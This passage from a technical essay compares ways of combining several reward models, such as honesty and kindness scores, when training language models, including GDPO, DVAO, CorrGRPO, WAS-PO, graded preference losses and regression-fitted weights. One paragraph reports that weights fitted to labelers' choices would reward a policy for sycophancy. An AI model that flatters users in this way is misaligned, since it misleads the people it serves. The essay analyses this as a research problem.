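This extra pressure on rare failures may help explain GDPO's results on length. With the 1.5B model, both methods had nearly perfect length scores after about 100 training steps. The longest responses began to grow after about 400 steps under GRPO but kept getting shorter under GDPO. A developer might want this pressure for a strict safety rule, but it is riskier for a reward model, because once all the responses are similar, much of the difference between their scores may be error.

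### Successors that restore the raw exchange rate

Two later methods improve on GDPO in their own tests while undoing its change to the exchange rate. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, z-score each reward and then weight it by its standard deviation:

advantage = (w₁σ₁z₁ + w₂σ₂z₂) / (w₁σ₁ + w₂σ₂).

Multiplying a z-score by its standard deviation gives the raw score minus the group's mean. The top line is therefore the ordinary weighted sum, shifted to average zero, so DVAO ranks the responses to a prompt exactly as GRPO does and differs only in the size of its updates.

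Jiang and colleagues trained two models on mathematics, with rewards for accuracy and length, and two others on tool calling, with rewards for correctness and format. All the rewards were rule-based, and every method started from equal weights. The table shows the smaller model for each task, with four billion parameters for mathematics and three billion for tool calling.

| Method | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: within length limit | Tool calling: accuracy | Tool calling: correct format |
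|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.8% | 90.4% | 36.1% | 5.7% |
| GRPO on the weighted sum | 39.0% | 96.4% | 51.0% | 60.5% |
| Separate z-scores | 38.8% | 96.2% | 53.5% | 64.7% |
| GDPO | 13.4% | 97.8% | 52.7% | 65.9% |
| DVAO | 42.2% | 99.9% | 56.7% | 76.7% |

GDPO did much worse on mathematics than the model did before training. Separate normalization is an unlikely cause, because Jiang and colleagues describe GDPO as differing from the method in the row above only in the final batch-level step. NVIDIA's experiments on similar tasks showed no such collapse. The failure probably comes from something in this training setup and is weak evidence about exchange rates.

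Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, also keep the raw weighted sum and change only the divisor. They point out that a reward with a large scale dominates the standard deviation of the total. In their example, the variance of one of the three rewards makes up 91% of the total's variance. They divide instead by the square root of the sum of all the correlations between rewards, including each reward's correlation with itself, which is 1.

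They tested this on programming, with seven rule-based rewards for properties such as valid syntax, passing all tests and running quickly. The largest model, with seven billion parameters, solved 55 of 228 held-out problems after CorrGRPO, compared with 37 after GDPO and 36 after GRPO. Its average scores across four benchmarks were 51.5% with CorrGRPO, 48.9% with GDPO and 47.3% with GRPO. For the three smaller models, GDPO and GRPO were within 0.2 percentage points of each other on average, and CorrGRPO led GRPO by 0.8 to 2.3 points. On tool calling, a seven-billion-parameter model averaged 61.0% with CorrGRPO and 58.3% with GRPO.

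| Method | Divisor | Top response in the four-response example |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Standard deviation of the total | Fourth |
| DVAO | Weighted sum of the rewards' standard deviations | Fourth |
| CorrGRPO | Square root of the summed correlations | Fourth |
| MO-GRPO and GDPO | Each reward's own standard deviation | Third |

Since the first three methods rank the responses to a prompt identically, the gains of DVAO and CorrGRPO over GRPO must come from how much each prompt contributes to learning. On prompts where the rewards conflict, DVAO makes smaller updates than GRPO, while CorrGRPO makes larger updates the more negative the correlation is.

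CorrGRPO can also make trivial differences matter again, through the correlation between rewards. In the four-response example, the correlation between honesty and kindness is −0.95, although the honesty scores differ by only 0.01. The fourth response's advantage is about 6.2, whereas it would be 2 if all four responses were equally honest.

### Correlated rewards

If two rewards partly measure the same thing, a weighted sum counts the shared part twice. A developer who trained two nearly identical kindness models and gave each the full weight for kindness would double its influence. Olaleye and colleagues' Whitened Advantage Summation (WAS-PO) corrects for this. It z-scores each reward across the batch, converts the results into uncorrelated components that stay as close as possible to the original rewards, and applies the weights to those components.

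Whether this is a correction or a distortion depends on what the weights mean. Olaleye and colleagues point out that if the weights apply to the raw rewards, no adjustment for correlation is needed. Honesty and helpfulness may rise together because accurate answers are useful, but a developer might still regard them as two separate reasons to prefer an answer.

The method can also train a policy against one of its own rewards. With two rewards weighted a and b, the one with the lower weight gets a negative effective weight when their correlation exceeds

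2ab / (a² + b²).

With weights of 1 and 0.3, a reversal requires the correlation between the two rewards to exceed 0.55. With weights of 0.48 and 0.52, the threshold is 0.997, so only nearly identical rewards would trigger a reversal. Olaleye and colleagues observed a reversal on school mathematics problems with weights of 1 for accuracy and 0.3 for format. A response earned the format reward only if its answer was also correct, so the two rewards had a correlation of about 0.98 early in training. The average format reward then fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising.

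On tool calling, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on two, three or four rule-based rewards. With three rewards and seven random seeds, the average training reward was 1.130 for WAS-PO, 1.089 for GDPO and 1.013 for GRPO. Accuracy on held-out prompts, in the same order, was 0.438, 0.446 and 0.397. With four rewards, WAS-PO again had the highest training reward, but its held-out accuracy was about 0.03 lower than either other method's. With two rewards, it scored lower than GDPO on both measures. They do not recommend WAS-PO for improving held-out accuracy.

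Their training reward is the weighted sum of the raw scores, so ranking the methods by it assumes the raw exchange rate between the scores. That is reasonable when the developer designed the scores and chose their units. For an honesty model and a kindness model, a higher weighted sum would mean little until someone had settled the units in some other way.

WAS-PO also differs from GDPO in using one standard deviation per reward for the whole batch, which avoids magnifying small differences on a single prompt. In training with two rewards, a version without the whitening step scored 0.965, and GDPO scored 0.986. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the change in scale, because the batch version also subtracts the batch's mean instead of the prompt's, so responses to easy prompts tend to get positive advantages. A fairer test for reward models would be to subtract each prompt's mean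 and then divide by a standard deviation shared across prompts.

### Spread and the speed of learning

Jiang and colleagues justify DVAO by saying that a reward with more variance carries a stronger learning signal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to take this seriously. It proves a lower bound on the time a policy learning from one reward model needs to raise its expected reward by a fixed amount. The bound is proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average variance of the rewards for the starting policy's responses to a prompt. If V is 1,000 times smaller, the bound is ten times larger.

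Accuracy does not remove this obstacle, because accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks responses. If a reward model ranks every pair correctly but gives all likely responses nearly the same score, training with it can be slower than training with a much less accurate one. The variance of its scores also depends on the policy, so the same reward model may work quickly for one language model and slowly for another. In experiments with models of up to eight billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that training on a proxy reward could work better than training on the true reward if the proxy had more variance.

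But a large spread can also come from noise. In a simulation by Ichihara and colleagues, a policy chose among 50 actions, and three rewards each carried information about the same underlying value, with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. The second reward also fell as the first rose. GRPO mostly followed the noisiest reward and learned the other two slowly or not at all. MO-GRPO, which equalizes the spreads, found a better policy sooner.

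A small spread is just as ambiguous. The honesty scores for a prompt may be close together because noisy raters shrank the honesty model's whole scale, or because the responses are about equally honest. Enlarging the differences makes sense only in the first case. Dividing all of a model's scores by one fixed number can correct a shrunken scale while leaving small differences on a particular prompt small. Razin and colleagues normalize their reward models for a similar reason, so that variance reflects how well a model separates responses and not merely the size of its scores.

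### Earlier experiments with moral theories and principles

Ecoffet and Lehman had already tried variance normalization in reinforcement learning. They trained agents in small grid worlds based on trolley problems, in which an agent can, for example, cause one death to prevent several. They specified each moral theory's rewards by hand, so the experiments did not involve learned preferences.

Their variance voting estimates the long-run value of every available action under each theory. For each theory, it takes the variance of these values across the actions in each state, averages it over the states the agent encounters, and divides the values by the square root of that average. It then picks the action with the highest credence-weighted sum. Unlike GDPO, it uses one divisor per theory for all decisions, so a decision with little at stake under a theory still has little at stake after normalization.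 The exchange rate between theories still depends on the policy, which affects both the states the agent reaches and the value of acting in them. In their experiments, the exchange rate stabilized during training.

They also tested Nash voting, which does not normalize rewards. Each theory acts as a separate learner with a limited supply of votes, which it can cast for or against actions at each step. The algorithm multiplies each theory's votes by the credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total. Theories with equal credence therefore have equal voting power, whatever the scales of their rewards.

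Nash voting invites tactical voting. A theory that slightly prefers one action may use its whole voting budget on it, so a compromise that is no theory's favourite cannot win. A theory also has no reason to save votes in an episode where it has little at stake. Training was also often unstable. However, Ecoffet and Lehman found Nash voting less sensitive than variance voting to adding irrelevant options.

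The closest experiment to the honesty and kindness case is Williams's *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*. GPT-3.5-Turbo compared pairs of responses on a dozen principles, including factuality, toxicity, empathy and sycophancy. Williams trained a separate preference model on the verdicts for each principle and combined their scores in seven ways:

- a weighted sum, with weights fitted to human preferences
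- the minimum
- a softened minimum, which gives low scores more weight
- the mean minus a penalty for disagreement between the models
- a low quantile, set at one third
- the median
- the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n scores

All seven rules did better than a single preference model, but Williams found no clear difference between them. Six were about equally accurate at predicting human choices on a public dataset. Williams did not run this test on the rule with the disagreement penalty. Williams also used all seven rules to train GPT-2-medium and compared the resulting policies with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The differences in win rates were indistinguishable from noise.

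This is surprising, since most of these rules depend on both the zero point and the scale of each preference model. The paper describes no step that puts the scores on a common scale. The geometric mean as written also needs positive scores, because an even root of a negative product is not a real number. The paper does not explain how Williams obtained positive scores.

Correlation between the principles could explain part of the result. If all the scores rose and fell with one underlying quality, the sum, minimum, median and low quantile would all rank responses by that quality, whatever the scale and zero of each model. Williams reports that some correlations were fairly strong. Others were weak, especially those between sycophancy and the other principles, so the models probably did not all measure the same thing.

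If the preference models' constants had differed greatly on a prompt, the minimum score would have depended only on the model with the lowest constant. Williams found that accuracy fell when fewer principles were included, so the minimum should then have done worse than the weighted sum. It did about as well, which suggests that the constants were fairly similar, that some unreported step aligned them, or that the models agreed on most pairs.

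The tests were also poorly suited to detecting differences in balance. Humans and GPT-4-Turbo both judged which response was better overall, and two policies can win equally often on overall quality even if one is more honest and the other is kinder. Williams compared the trained policies across all seven rules only for GPT-2-medium, which has about a twentieth as many parameters as Llama 2 7B. A more sensitive test would use prompts on which the principles conflict, such as the question about the short story, and score each policy on each principle separately.

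## Data on preference strength and on trade-offs between principles

Normalization works with the scores a developer already has. To get evidence about the exchange rate between honesty and kindness, the developer must either collect other data or extract more information from the existing comparisons. An old proposal in economics does the latter, using people's limited ability to tell options apart as the common unit.

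### Just-noticeable differences

A just-noticeable difference is the smallest change that a person detects with some fixed probability, usually 75%. Francis Edgeworth suggested in 1881 using it to compare pleasure between people, writing that "just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable."

Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, derive this idea from an axiom. In their model, person i has a utility function uᵢ and a threshold δᵢ, and prefers x to y only if uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y) exceeds δᵢ. One extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, for example, falls below the threshold. Society has a threshold δ₀ of its own. The axiom, called Consistency, concerns changes that affect one person and leave everyone else's goods exactly as they were. Society should prefer such a change if and only if that person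 does. A gain just above δᵢ must then raise social utility by more than δ₀, and a gain just below δᵢ must not. One just-noticeable difference is therefore worth the same to society whoever receives it, and

u₀ = c + Σ (δ₀ / δᵢ) · uᵢ.

The formula holds for outcomes that differ, for each person, by a whole number of just-noticeable differences. Ng reached the same result in 1975 from a different axiom, that society should prefer x to y if at least half its members do and none prefers y.

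The proposal is still disputed. Alexandrie (2023), in *Two impossibility results for social choice under individual indifference intransitivity*, counts Goodman and Markowitz (1952) among its supporters and Arrow and Sen among its critics. Alexandrie also proves that Consistency conflicts with Ng's majority axiom. Suppose society adds up just-noticeable differences and ignores any total of one or less. If one of two people gains 1.1 and the other loses 0.9, Ng's axiom requires society to approve, but society ignores the net gain of 0.2. Consistency also conflicts with the requirement that society be indifferent to two changes together if it is indifferent to each separately. If two people each gain 0.6, society ignores either gain alone but not the total of 1.2.

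Bradley-Terry scores already use Edgeworth's unit, the just-noticeable difference. Comparisons identify only value divided by noise, so a 75% chance of picking the better response corresponds to a gap of log 3, about 1.10 points, on every reward model. A developer who adds raw honesty and kindness scores with equal weights applies Edgeworth's method to principles instead of persons. In the short story example, the comforting falsehood C is 0.9 just-noticeable differences kinder than the blunt truth A when k = 1, and 5.5 when k = 6.

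Differences that are equally easy to detect need not be equally important morally. Argenziano and Gilboa motivate their rule with cases such as parking spaces, where a disabled driver notices every extra hundred metres and other drivers may not. The rule is plausible there because the person who notices more also bears more of the burden. Raters of honesty and kindness, however, judge effects on somebody else. If Consistency were applied to principles, a difference in honesty that raters cannot detect would have no importance, yet a falsehood that nobody detects can do more harm than an obvious one.

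Argenziano and Gilboa discuss a counterexample of their own. A connoisseur perceives many steps of quality between two bottles of wine and a layperson perceives few, so the rule gives the connoisseur the better bottle. This seems unfair because the layperson could have learned to appreciate good wine. They reply that a fuller model would cover several periods, so society could give the layperson good wine now to refine their taste for later. Applied to honesty, this would mean counting the differences that raters could learn to notice with training in fact-checking. But then the weight of honesty would depend on how much training the developer assumed.

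Even within one principle, just-noticeable differences may be unequal. Thurstone, in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, imagines three handwriting specimens, each harder to judge than the one before, with the spread of judgments growing by half at each step. If 71% of judges prefer the second to the first and 71% prefer the third to the second, the gap in quality between the second and third is one and a half times the gap between the first and second. Narens and Mausfeld (1992) question the psychological relevance of many quantitative relationships in perception research, such as comparisons of sensitivity between one sense and another.

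### Graded preferences

Raters can also report how strongly they prefer a response. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five annotators usually judged each pair of responses. They chose the better response and rated it slightly better, better or much better, recorded as a strength m of 1, 2 or 3. Their agreement on direction and strength together was only moderate, at 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.88 after the researchers kept the three most similar labels for each pair, dropped pairs where these were still far apart, and dropped pairs whose average rounded to zero.

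They compared three losses on the remaining data, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Here d is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected response, and the figures are overall scores on RewardBench, a test of reward models.

| Loss | Formula | Trained from the language model | Trained from a model of helpfulness ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −log σ(d) | 91.5 | 92.7 |
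| Margin | −log σ(d − m) | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | −m · log σ(d) | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss, which the researchers introduced, has the same effect as repeating a pair m times. It produced the most accurate models, but it does not make the size of a score gap proportional to the strength of the preference. Suppose a share p of labelers prefer C with strength m₁ and the rest prefer A with strength m₂. The loss is lowest when

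d = log(p / (1 − p)) + log(m₁ / m₂).

If 73% prefer C, d is 1 whether everyone on both sides says "slightly" or everyone says "much". Strength affects the result only when the two sides report different strengths.

When labelers are unanimous, the gap d has no finite optimum under the scaled loss, so its size again depends on the length of training. In the simplified model of training used earlier for unanimous raters, a pair with a strength of 3 has a gap of 2.95 after the same amount of training that gives a pair with a strength of 1 a gap of 1.82. With much longer training, the gaps are 7.1 and 6, so the stronger preference has a gap only about 18% larger, although its reported strength is three times as great.

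The margin loss ties the scores to the labels more directly, because it penalizes a gap of m as heavily as the ordinary loss penalizes a gap of zero. But the developer chooses the values of m, and could have used 2, 4 and 6 instead of 1, 2 and 3. A squared error, (d − m)², where d is the score gap, would make the average label the best-fitting gap, so the scores would be in units of labeled preference strength.

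The wording of the question put to labelers matters whichever loss a developer uses. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, labelers compare responses on overall quality. If a developer instead asked separately how much more honest and how much kinder a response was, "much more honest" and "much kinder" could differ greatly in importance, unless labelers used the same unit for both, as Inti does.

### Absolute ratings

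Some reward models learn from ratings of individual responses. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained a model to predict ratings on 19 objectives, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They point out that turning ratings into comparisons discards information, because a pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3.

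Ratings also determine a zero and a scale for each objective, because adding a constant to a model's predictions or doubling them makes them fit the ratings worse. Longer training will not inflate the scores without limit. Random error also matters less, because errors that balance above and below the average rating cancel out. They cannot balance at the ends of the scale, where a rater can err in only one direction.

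Ratings don't establish whether a 4 on one attribute is worth as much as a 4 on another. Suppose raters give A, the blunt truth, a 5 for honesty and C, the comforting falsehood, a 1. If the lowest kindness rating means "insulting", they might give A a 3 for kindness and C a 5. With weights of 0.48 on honesty and 0.52 on kindness, A beats C by 3.96 to 3.08. If the lowest rating instead means "makes no effort to comfort", A gets a 1 for kindness and C wins by 3.08 to 2.92, even though the raters' opinions of the responses are the same. A scale that runs from the worst imaginable response to the best is in effect range normalization over the responses raters can imagine.

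Developers sometimes treat the points as equal anyway. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained one network to produce both a Bradley-Terry score and a rating on each of several attributes. One version of their reward is the plain average of the attribute ratings, so a point of verbosity counts as much as a point of any other attribute. Another version averages the ratings with the Bradley-Terry score, which adds points on a rating scale to log-odds. The combined reward did about as well as the Bradley-Terry score from the same network in their tests of overall quality, but such tests provide little evidence about the exchange rate.

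### Weights fitted to overall judgments

A developer can also fit the exchange rate directly to labelers' overall judgments, without training a third reward model on them first. Let Δh and Δk be the differences between two responses in honesty and kindness scores. Logistic regression finds the weights that best predict the overall choices under the model

P(first response preferred overall) = σ(w_h · Δh + w_k · Δk).

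As with the third model, the fitted weights compensate for any change of scale. Multiplying all the kindness scores by c divides the fitted w_k by c, because (w_k / c) · (c · Δk) = w_k · Δk. Noise in the overall judgments divides both weights by the same number, so it does not affect their ratio.

Suppose 60% of labelers prefer the blunt truth A to the comforting falsehood C, and 35% prefer the vague answer B to C. The log-odds are 0.41 and −0.62. With k = 1, these give 2w_h − w_k = 0.41 and w_h − w_k = −0.62.

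| | k = 1 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted honesty weight | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Fitted kindness weight | 1.64 | 0.27 |
| Total for A | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| Total for B | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Total for C | 1.64 | 1.64 |

Comparing A with C alone would not have been enough, because it gives one equation for two unknown weights. The data must include pairs with different mixtures of honesty and kindness, and the estimates become unreliable if the two scores nearly always rise and fall together.

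A penalty on large weights, which some statistical software applies by default, can make the results depend on the scale of the scores again, because it shrinks the weight of a model with small scores more than that of a model with large scores. Developers can avoid this by leaving out the penalty or by standardizing the scores first, which here is only a convenience. Regression will also usually give the kindness model a lower weight if its scores are inaccurate. The lower weight helps to predict the labelers' choices, but it doesn't show that they care little about kindness.

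When Williams fitted weights in this way, only sycophancy received a negative one. A higher score on that principle meant a less sycophantic response, so the negative weight suggests that the labelers favoured flattery and undue agreement. Williams concludes that the responses they preferred were more sycophantic than the ones they rejected. But a negative weight shows this only for responses that score equally on the other principles, and correlations between principles can reverse a weight's sign. Such a reversal is less likely here because sycophancy correlates only weakly with the other principles.

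Fitting weights in this way carries out Ross's proposal to infer exchange rates from judgments about what to do, using the labelers' judgments. The fitted weights describe the labelers' trade-offs but do not justify them. This matters for the sycophancy result, because a developer who adopted the fitted weights would reward the policy for flattering users, which the labelers liked. Williams suggests setting the weight to zero or making it positive instead, which predicts the dataset slightly less well but may bring the policy closer to what people really want. The developer then chooses that weight by their own judgment. Regression is still useful here because it shows the developer which of the labelers' trade-offs to examine.

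Wang, Xiong and colleagues use a small network to weight the objectives differently for each prompt, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. They trained it on overall preferences from ten datasets while keeping the model of the ratings fixed. They wanted safety to count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and hardly at all in a mathematics problem. They also subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each rating, chosen to remove the correlation between the two, because most of the ratings rose with verbosity. The resulting model scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model it was built from. The improvement could come from the ratings, the verbosity correction or the varying weights.

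If score differences measured importance, a network that varies the weights by prompt would be unnecessary. Responses to a mathematics problem would differ little in safety, so constant weights would already give safety little influence. Varying the weights can correct for scores that exaggerate trivial differences on some prompts. But if the scores are comparable across prompts, varying the weights can lead to choices that are worse on every principle, as narrow normalization does.

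A developer can also postpone the choice of weights. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on simulated control tasks, such as landing a spacecraft and closing a drawer, with a separate reward model for each of several simulated teachers. It trains a set of policies with different weights on the teachers and lets each user pick one, rather than learning the weights from feedback. If the set covered every possible weighting, rescaling a reward model would only change which weights produced which policy. A limited set can still depend on the scale. In the short story example, A wins whenever the weight on kindness is below 0.67 if k = 1, but only below 0.25 if k = 6, so evenly spaced weights would yield mostly honest policies in the first case and mostly comforting ones in the second. Users can still judge a policy directly by its behaviour, without knowing what a point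 of either score is worth.

### When labelers differ in intensity

Overall judgments raise the original problem again, because the labelers may care to different degrees. Suppose three of five labelers prefer the comforting falsehood by 1 unit, and the other two prefer the blunt truth by 5. On average the blunt truth is better by (2 × 5 − 3 × 1) / 5 = 1.4 units. If every labeler's preference had a strength of 1 unit, the falsehood would be better by 0.2. The votes are three to two in both cases, so a method that uses only the votes must choose the same response in both and will be wrong in one, even if more labelers with the same opinions are added.

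Strength labels can distinguish the cases. If the majority say "slightly" and the minority say "much", the formula for the scaled loss gives a gap of log(3/2) + log(1/3) = −0.69, which puts the blunt truth ahead. But the filtering in *HelpSteer2-Preference* would remove this information. With labels of 1, 1, 1, −3 and −3, it would keep the three most similar labels, the 1s, so the dataset would record a slight preference for the falsehood, although the average of all five labels is −0.6. The filter is meant to remove careless outliers, but it does not distinguish them from a minority with strong feelings. Keeping every label is also risky, because some people say "much better" more readily than others.

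Money could give a labeler a common unit for both principles. Suppose a labeler would give up 20 pence of pay to make a response one point more honest and 10 pence to make it one point kinder. A point of kindness is then worth half a point of honesty to them. If every kindness score were doubled, the labeler would pay 5 pence per point, and the ranking of responses would stay the same. Wealth affects both payments, so it largely cancels from their ratio.

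When a developer adds up payments from different people, differences in wealth do not cancel, so rich labelers would have more influence. In a 2024 article, Ng defends counting a dollar as a dollar in decisions about particular public projects and leaving equality to general taxes and transfers. For example, a project might gain the rich $8 million and cost the poor $5 million. If the government also taxes the rich $7 million more and gives the poor $6 million more, each group ends up $1 million better off. This defence doesn't apply to an AI developer, which has no such system of transfers to compensate users whose preferences lose. A developer could remove the advantage of wealth by giving every labeler the same budget, but would then be assuming that everyone has the same amount at stake, as equal-say normalization does for moral theories.

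Response times are another possible source. Argenziano and Gilboa mention them, along with self-reports and brain activity, as data that economists could add to choices. A standard model from psychology shows what they might contribute. A rater accumulates noisy evidence at an average rate v, which reflects the difference between the responses, and decides when the total reaches a threshold a in either direction. If the noise has a variance of one per unit of time, then

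log-odds of the better response = 2av,

average decision time = (a / v) · tanh(av).

More cautious raters have a higher threshold, which makes them slower and more accurate. With v = 0.5, raters with a threshold of 1 choose the better response 73% of the time, with an average response time of 0.92 units. Raters with a threshold of 2 choose it 88% of the time, with an average of 3.05 units. A Bradley-Terry model would give the second group score gaps twice as large, but the choices and times together imply the same v for both groups. Using response times can therefore remove the part of the scale that comes from caution.

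The remaining unit is the noise in the evidence, which may differ between honesty and kindness. The model also applies to the time a rater spends deciding, but when two responses are long, most of the recorded time goes on reading. A rater may also need several minutes to check a claim even when it would matter a great deal if the claim were false.
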